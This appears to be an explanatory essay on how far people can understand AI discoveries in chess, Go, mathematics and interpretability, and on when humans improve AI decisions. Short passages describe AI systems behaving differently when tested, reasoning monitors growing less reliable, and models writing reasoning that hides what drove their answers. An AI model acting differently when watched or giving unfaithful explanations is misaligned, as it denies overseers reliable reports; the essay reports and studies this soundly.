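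Experiments confirm one interpreter's reading of some metahuman papers on genetics, but the papers are ten years old. So at least some metahuman science is within human reach, as Deutsch would expect, but the interpreters still can't help anyone working at the frontier. If AI technology changed every few months and people needed ten years to explain each version, they would only ever understand obsolete versions. That would threaten people's relevance almost as much as cognitive closure would, and it is much more plausible.

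### What people need understanding for

People can predict what a technology will do without knowing how it works, as long as conditions stay close to those they have tested. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range it was exposed to during the search. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output was no longer steady for both tones. Thompson had to find those limits by heating and cooling the chip. Someone who understood the mechanism might have calculated them beforehand. That ability matters more when testing is dangerous or there is only one chance.

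Repair is also possible without understanding. When Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the same chip, the best version lost about 7% of its score, and a hundred more rounds of the search restored perfect performance. But this kind of trial and error requires a quick test of success and a setting where failure does little harm, so engineers could not have used it to correct the Mars Climate Orbiter.

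When people can't understand a result, they lose most in their ability to extend it to new problems. The argument about primes is still useful to anyone who learns it, but a trillion cases for two colours give little help with three colours. People could ask the machine to search again, but they would depend on it for every new question and might not know which questions were worth asking. Chiang's narrator suggests that human researchers would still notice uses that metahumans overlook, because metahumans do not share human concerns. That is plausible for choosing goals, but less plausible for judging which goals are feasible.

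Consent requires less technical knowledge than the other three. People can agree to something nobody can fully explain, such as an anaesthetic, if someone they have reason to trust tells them what it does, how often it goes wrong and what happens if they refuse. For most everyday technology, either a specialist understands the relevant part or many years of use have shown what to expect.

Recursive self-improvement could remove both of these supports. New designs might replace old ones before anyone had much experience with them, and the only specialists able to assess an AI's design might be other AIs, perhaps copies of the AI that produced it. People would then be consenting to the design based on its designer's assurances.

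Unlike a radio chip, an AI system can also respond to being tested. People normally rely on tests when they do not understand a mechanism, but a test is much weaker evidence if the system can recognise it and behave differently. Pachocki says future AIs must keep to human values whether or not they believe people are watching. OpenAI checks this mainly by monitoring the reasoning its models write out before they answer, but he reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

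He says the central problem in automating AI research is doing it in a way "that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", and hopes that companies will voluntarily slow down until they have agreed on safety standards. Slower development would give people time to read more of what AI produces and learn from experience with it, but it would not give a reason for the number 7,825 or guarantee that anyone could find familiar parts inside a neural network.

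## How far people can regain understanding

Chiang's fictional interpreters worked about ten years behind the science they studied. Real delays have ranged from days to years. The longest records come from board games, where programs overtook the best human players some time ago.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores the most promising continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the network had nevertheless developed many of the concepts human players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that players did not already have and tried to teach them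 to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which they wrote as a vector v. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a v that satisfied this condition at every step:

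v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's numbers along the preferred line, and z⁻ is those along a rejected line. The inequality requires the preferred line to show at least as much of the concept as the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. Many vectors can meet the condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that emerged late in training.

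Many of the resulting vectors described something players already knew, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with the effect of training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
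- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. The grandmasters, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and future champion Dommaraju Gukesh, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts that passed. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

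| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise this large, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

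One concept involved a bishop move that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance weakens the opponent's king, which makes it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept missed all four puzzles beforehand and solved two of four afterwards. The instruction failed to convey another concept, and a player who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle beforehand missed AlphaZero's move in a similar one afterwards.

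Schut and colleagues say it is difficult to name these concepts without oversimplifying them. The players learned from examples, without being given a rule, and could apply some of what they learned to new positions. This is more than knowing that a move is correct, but less than having a theory of why it works. The filters kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could acquire. The study appeared almost six years after AlphaZero, although players had by then copied some of the program's habits from its games, such as advancing pawns at the edge of the board.

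### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players improved much sooner after AI overtook them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other developers released superhuman programs in 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's choice. A move that left the player's chance three percentage points lower than KataGo's choice scored 97.

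The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. Before 2016, moves that departed from known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, but several results count against this as the full explanation:

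- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had left all earlier sequences by move 21.
- Players responded better even when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- The rise in new moves remained when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 AI moves to the earlier record, so that copies of them would no longer count as new.

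The timing makes AI the most likely cause, but it cannot rule out other changes in professional Go. The scores measure how well people play, not whether they can explain their moves. But improvement in unfamiliar positions suggests that players learned something general.

Chess and Go are unusually easy to learn from AI because the rules stay the same, a program can evaluate any move within seconds, and professionals spend their whole careers on one game. A researcher trying to understand a new discovery often has none of these advantages.

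### Simplifying AI proofs

Mathematics is a harder test, because people want to know why a theorem is true. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With n variables, trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is some fixed c above 0 for which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had found a method, with a computer-checked proof, that needs fewer steps than this for any such c once n is large enough.

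Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a website that labels the text as mainly AI-generated and "Human understanding: some parts". People were already working to understand the rest. On 28 October, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that sacrificed some of the method's speed for clarity. Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's proof.

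About a month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they described as elementary and self-contained, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. By then, a blogger with a doctorate in physics had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026).

Researchers also learned things that the AI's paper did not state. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the method saves no time in practice.

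Hundreds or even thousands of earlier results had assumed the hypothesis was true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed how to replace it with a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new method does not refute. Checking that the proof was correct would not have been enough, because they had to know what the new method can and cannot do.

People had improved an AI proof earlier that month too. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and theorists widely believed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old note in which he agreed but had no proof.

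An internal Anthropic model disproved the belief. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof and published it on 5 October as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026). Their method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this would save less than 2% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. The proof is valuable almost entirely for what theorists can learn from it.

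These are among the most favourable cases, because the results were famous and leading experts started work on them at once. Others have found AI proofs harder to understand. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof of one of his favourite open problems is presumably correct and starts from his earlier work, but that he will need time to understand it. Another researcher, in *Even more on AI and math*, describes an AI proof that solved one of the researcher's own problems. The proof looked well written but gave little intuition, and finding a new one seemed easier than working through it.

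Proofs written by people can be just as hard to follow. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." He says he understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

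### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician William Thurston made much the same point in 1994 when he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

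Solving a hard problem used to be a fairly good proxy for understanding it, because whoever solved it usually had to understand it first. An AI company can now announce a solution before anyone understands it. The later work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that understanding can still follow quickly, but someone has to want to do that work and has to get credit for it. An answer can also be a useful starting point. The researcher who disliked the AI proof admitted that it helped to know which way the problem would turn out.

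Some theoretical computer scientists want universities to change how they hire. Their statement, described in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), proposes that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example by asking for a talk at the blackboard. If departments followed this advice, explaining one AI proof well could help a researcher's career more than publishing ten other proofs.

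### Turning an AI's internal activity into text

A language model is harder to understand than a proof because it contains no written argument, only numbers that change as it processes and generates text. Interpretability is research into what those numbers represent and how they produce the model's output. Anthropic's team has said of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally", and that it aims to change this (*Transformer Circuits Thread*).

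One approach looks for directions that correspond to concepts, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Another has a language model describe the numbers in words. In December 2025, Anthropic listed work on "activation oracles", language models that researchers train to answer questions about their own internal activity. Researchers copy the numbers from one point in a model's processing and give them to the oracle with a question, such as whether the model is thinking about a particular subject. They train the oracle on cases where they know the answer, then use it where they don't.

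When a tool correctly answers a question about a model, people learn something about what the model is representing at that moment, but not how it arrived at that representation or what it would do in another situation. Such tools can therefore be useful long before anyone can fully explain the model.

Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making good progress on translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

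Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had described a similar change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now prefers tasks that let it test whether a method helps make today's models safer.

Neither team has shown that a full explanation is impossible. They changed their priorities because the work was slow and models were improving quickly. A monitor could warn of deception without a theory of the model, just as a smoke alarm helps people who know nothing about how fires spread. But people who rely on a monitor can only react to its warnings, while a fuller explanation might let them design a system that avoids the problem.

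### AI as the explainer

AI can also explain its discoveries, or those of other systems, in conversation. Fortnow points out that a reader stuck on a step in a proof can now ask an AI for help, where before they might have had to write to the authors. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT to learn about the problem and explore definitions, although they say the main ideas were their own. An AI can adapt an explanation to what the reader already knows and answer the same question many times. Schut and colleagues suggest that chess players could similarly try other moves and see how AlphaZero would respond.

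An explanation of a theorem can succeed even if it doesn't describe how the AI found the proof, because the reader can check each step, perhaps with help from a proof-checking program. But when people ask why an AI made a particular decision, they need a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually produced the decision. A convincing explanation may be false, and people who cannot see inside the system have little to check it against.

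A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave plausible arguments for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had thought about the question.

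Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a system, can also mislead. Schut and colleagues cite research showing that people may read their own expectations into these maps, and that the maps can be provably wrong. Training can make the problem worse if it rewards explanations that people like, because people often like explanations that are clear and familiar, even when they are false.

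Researchers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the result changes. In the 2023 experiment, removing the pattern from the examples changed the models' answers, which showed that the pattern had influenced them. Schut and colleagues ran a similar test with familiar chess concepts. When they shifted the network's internal numbers in the direction of a concept, AlphaZero solved more puzzles that required it. The grandmasters also received part of AlphaZero's actual search instead of an explanation written afterwards, although they still had to work out which moves mattered.

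A person who learns from an AI explanation without testing it may feel that they understand the system but predict its behavior no better than before. They should at least check whether the explanation lets them predict what the system will do in a new case.

### Discovery against explanation

Even good explanations may come too slowly to keep up with new results. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Later that month, when students told him about the 3-SAT result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog, "Even as we struggle to digest the previous courses, the endless buffet continues!"

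A simple calculation shows what determines the delay. If D new results arrive each month and people explain E of them, the backlog after t months is:

backlog = starting backlog + (D − E) · t

The wait for the newest result is the backlog divided by E, if people take the results in order. The table starts with OpenAI's 372 problems. The monthly rates are invented, since nobody has measured how fast mathematicians can explain such results.

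| New results per month | Explained per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for the newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | Under 2 weeks |
| 50 | 30 | 612 | 20 months |
| 50 | 60 | 252 | 4 months |
| 50, doubling every six months | 60 | 950 | 16 months |
| 50, doubling every six months | 60, doubling every six months | 112 | 2 weeks |

Doubling the rate of explanation from 30 to 60 a month is enough if discovery stays steady, but if discovery keeps accelerating, explanation has to accelerate too. AI can write explanations faster, but people still have to read them, and their reading speed does not double every six months. More people could read, or each could specialise more narrowly, which would leave each person understanding a smaller share of the whole.

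People don't need to explain everything, however. Many results are unimportant, and one good idea may explain dozens of them. If only ten of the 50 new results each month deserve attention, a community that can explain 30 will clear its backlog in less than two years. But it is hard to choose the right ten before anyone understands them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was famous, so experts knew at once that its refutation mattered, but an important result on an obscure problem might go unexplained for years.

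Delay also does more harm in some fields than in others. A theorem stays true, so an explanation that arrives ten years late is still worth having. But by the time researchers can explain an AI system, newer ones may have replaced it, and the explanation would help researchers understand those only to the extent that they work the same way.

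## When a person adds anything to an AI's work

A person can improve an AI's work without fully understanding it, but has to know when to overrule it. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person then reviews the answers, corrects four of the ten errors, and replaces six right answers with wrong ones. The team scores 90 + 4 − 6 = 88, so the AI would have done better alone.

### The break-even rule

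Let a be the AI's accuracy. The rescue rate, q, is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects. The spoil rate, s, is the share of its right answers that the person turns into wrong ones. Then:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) · q − a · s

The team beats the AI when the gain, (1 − a) · q, is larger than the loss, a · s. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

q / s > a / (1 − a)

In the example, the rescue rate is 40% and the spoil rate is 6.7%, a ratio of 6. If the AI is 90% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 9 for the person to add anything, because there are nine right answers to spoil for every error. At 99% accuracy, it has to exceed 99.

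| AI accuracy | Ratio the person must exceed | Spoil rate at which correcting 40% of errors only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

Synergy also requires the team to beat the person working alone, but if the AI is more accurate than the person, beating the AI is enough.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a version of this rule for yes-or-no decisions. They then applied it to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. Three of the seven showed synergy. Their counts allow a direct comparison of one success and one failure:

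| | Knee scans | Colorectal videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Team | 77% | 80% |
| Rescue rate | 66% | 42% |
| Spoil rate | 20% | 5.5% |
| Ratio achieved | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed to beat the AI | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The clinicians reading knee scans corrected a larger share of the AI's errors, but they overruled so many of its right answers that the team did worse than the AI alone.

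By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in the four studies without synergy mostly listened to the AI too little. Those who started with a wrong diagnosis kept it against correct AI advice 66% of the time, while those who started with the right diagnosis abandoned it for wrong advice only 14% of the time. This is a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suggest, in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

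### Why the overlap of errors matters more than average skill

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right. A reviewer who gets 85 right, all of them among those 90, cannot correct any of the AI's errors. Another reviewer gets only 60 right, including eight of the ten that the AI gets wrong. If this second reviewer and the AI worked as a team and always chose the right answer when they disagreed, the team would score 98.

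*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions covering general knowledge, long documents, fact-checking and deception. The model got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between the two would have raised accuracy to only about 78%.

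Discussion sometimes raises this limit. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. In 5.5% of cases, the team found the right answer although neither the players nor their AIs had it at first. The organisers chose questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, so this figure may be unusually high.

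Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far errors overlap. They had 145 people and five types of neural network sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. In their model, a person or machine has a hidden score for each category. The right category tends to score higher, but random errors disturb the scores. The signal is how far the right category stands out from those errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one partner's errors and the other's. For two equally good partners, combining their answers multiplies the strength of the signal by:

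√(2 / (1 + ρ))

If ρ is 1, the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. Steyvers and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.4 for a person and a machine, and about 0.7 for two people or two machines. A person and a machine therefore gain about 20% from working together, compared with about 8% for two people or two machines.

This advantage disappears if one partner is much weaker. Steyvers and colleagues predicted when mixed pairs would succeed, using correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine and 0.71 between two machines. With those values, their formula implies that a person's signal must be at least 72% as strong as a machine's for the pair to beat two equally good machines. The minimum would still be 41% if the person's errors were unrelated to the machine's.

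Steyvers and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with pairs of people and pairs of machines, rather than with the best member alone. Comparing pairs with pairs is more useful for a company choosing between a human reviewer and a second AI. However, the people never had to decide whom to believe, because a statistical model trained on photographs with known categories combined the answers.

### Why confidence does not guarantee a better team

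A human-AI team can try to use its members' different strengths by following whichever partner is more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two conditions for a team to outperform its members: greater confidence must go with greater accuracy, and the members must make different errors. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that good confidence estimates cannot guarantee success.

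Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The questions have yes-or-no answers, and each partner gives a probability of "yes".
- Each partner is calibrated. Of the cases to which a partner gives a 70% chance of "yes", for example, 70% turn out to be "yes".
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a single answer.
- The rule has to work however the partners' errors are related, without any record of their past answers to learn from.

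Peng and colleagues showed that the only rules certain never to do worse than the least accurate partner are those that essentially always follow the same partner. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident partner can all do worse than every member of the team. The following invented example shows how this can happen:

| Cases | AI's confidence in its answer | Person's confidence in their answer | AI right | Person right | More confident partner right |
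|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 80% | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 25 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 225 | | | 190 | 190 | 180 |

Both partners are calibrated. For example, the AI is 80% confident in 125 cases and right in 100 of them. But whenever the two disagree, the more confident one is wrong. A team with records of past cases could discover this, follow the less confident partner and get 200 cases right. So synergy is possible, but only if the team knows something about how its members' errors are related.

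The theorem has an exception for certainty. A calibrated partner who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong, so a team can safely let one partner decide and the other overrule only when certain. People are sometimes certain and wrong, which makes the exception less useful in practice.

### Ways of combining people and AI

When an AI advises a person, it recommends an answer and the person decides. The person can over-rely on the AI by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. Correct advice contradicted the person's own judgment in 21% of cases, and people accepted it in only 34% of those. Wrong advice contradicted their judgment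 in 13% of cases, and they rejected it in 80% of those. On these averages, people lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting correct advice and gained about ten by rejecting wrong advice, so the AI would have done better alone.

Xu and colleagues found signs of over-reliance instead. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but their improvement on the ones it got wrong was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling people to trust AI more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so to reduce both, people have to get better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

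**Combining independent judgments.** Berger and colleagues also tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. If all three make independent errors and each person has accuracy h, the group beats the AI when:

(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

Two people who are each right more than 75% of the time could therefore improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, each would need to be right more than about 91% of the time.

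This method beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. But the same cases were often hard for both people and AI. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. Compared with the AI alone, the gains and losses averaged about six points each, so they cancelled out. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It typically fails when the first person and the AI make the same error, because they then agree and nobody checks the case again.

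**Delegation by case.** The AI handles some cases and a person handles the rest. This fails when a case goes to the partner who is worse at it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a less accurate AI can make a better partner if its confidence better predicts its errors. Suppose one AI gets 90 of 100 cases right but is equally confident about all of them. Another gets only 85 right but marks 25 cases as doubtful, including 13 of its 15 errors. If a person takes those 25 cases and gets 20 right, the total rises to 93. The same person could not improve on the first AI without knowing which cases to take.

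In practice, an AI's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. When Xu and colleagues sent questions to people or the model according to confidence, accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than with the model alone, a difference too small for their experiment to detect reliably. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

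People also judge poorly when to let an AI act on its own. In part of the trivia tournament, AI agents could answer without asking their human teammates. The humans' only control was to silence an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, but 73% of these decisions came later than they should have, often after the agent had already lost points.

**Dividing a task into parts.** A team can give each part of a task to whoever does it better, but someone has to divide the task correctly. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts on average, and people answered the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 42 on advanced science questions, but both figures come from small samples. It did not help with detecting deception. When given a conversation about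 gardening, the model divided up the gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Few researchers have studied this approach. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that only three of 106 experiments assigned parts of a task in advance.

**Human direction with AI execution.** A person chooses the goal, the AI does the work, and the person decides whether to continue, change course or stop. This arrangement suits the research agents described earlier, which ran experiments well but abandoned their best hypotheses too soon. The person can fail by keeping decisions the AI would make better, or by approving work they cannot judge. The break-even rule still applies to each change of direction, but it is harder to use because nobody sees how the abandoned project would have turned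 out.

### What accuracy leaves out

A person may have information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula.

A person's private information can be valuable even if that person is not very accurate alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both results are positive and rest on separate evidence, the chance is 83%, which might justify treatment.

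If the doctor and the AI based their conclusions on the same evidence, the second positive result might add nothing, leaving the chance at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the results as independent would think it was 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, advice never harms a person who correctly accounts for the overlap. But if people keep making the mistake while AI improves, the AI alone eventually does better than the team.

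People can also give their private information to the AI. They would then still contribute, but as a source of information rather than a judge of the AI's answers.

The break-even rule assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. For many important decisions, somebody first has to choose the goal, and an AI's accuracy cannot show whether that goal is good. Errors may also differ in how much harm they do. In the opening example, the person corrected four of the AI's errors and introduced six new ones. If each of the four would have killed a patient and each of the six only led to an unnecessary blood test, the team's 88 would be better than the AI's 90.

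The value of human involvement also depends on its cost. In an experiment reported in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), the AI was right only about 60% of the time. When human help was free, the learned policies used it often and beat the AI alone. As the cost rose, they used it less often and more selectively. Human steps also take time, which matters more as AI gets faster.

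### Whether a weaker partner can help a much stronger one

The break-even ratio of 99 for an AI with 99% accuracy applies to a person who reviews every answer. The ratio can be much lower if the AI can flag its likely errors and the person reviews only those. Suppose the AI answers 1,000 questions, makes ten errors and marks 12 answers as doubtful, six of which are wrong. Its accuracy on those 12 is 50%, so the ratio only has to exceed 1. A person who gets eight of the 12 right raises the number of correct answers from 990 to 992. But the gain is small, and a second AI might review the doubtful answers better.

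A weaker partner can also help if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. A reliable check never rejects a right answer, so the spoil rate is zero and every error it catches is a gain. However, a computer can often do such checks too.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested weaker partners using three AI models and 150 competition math problems. They let one model's answer replace another's if enough of the replacing model's eight attempts agreed. With a less accurate helper, the stronger model's accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, depending on how much agreement they required, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. Having a model write and run programs worked better. When at least six of eight attempts had to agree,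 the programs corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and replaced no right answers with wrong ones. The same model wrote the programs and the original answers, so it gained from a different method without a more capable partner.

People may likewise help a stronger AI if they notice different things. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests of deception, people recognised attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. People scored 83% and the model 82%, although the model was far ahead on most other tasks. The people were not experts and the model was not among the strongest available, so specialists might contribute more, and people might contribute less when working with a newer model.

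A person with useful knowledge still has to learn when to trust it over the AI's answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, teams tended to do better than their best member with this feedback and worse without it. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. But the result makes sense, because people cannot learn which explanations to trust if they never find out which were right, and in research that may take years.

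## Experiments that compare people, AI and teams of both

Most experiments on human-AI teams do not measure AI working alone, so they can show that teams outperform people alone (augmentation) but not that they outperform both people alone and AI alone (synergy). But enough experiments have included AI alone to estimate how well teams do on average.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from spotting faked videos to writing text, so the researchers converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for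 sample size. If the standard deviation is ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

The teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but they scored 0.23 below whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. This is augmentation without synergy. The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) | 95% interval |
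|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered most. One of the studies shows this clearly because it used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. The break-even ratio was about 2.7 in both tasks, but people exceeded it only when identifying birds.

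Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the weaker partner could often overrule the stronger one. Few experiments tested the opposite arrangement, in which the AI decides after hearing from the person. If the pattern holds when a person makes the final decision, a team that shows synergy today will tend to lose it once the AI becomes better at the task than the person.

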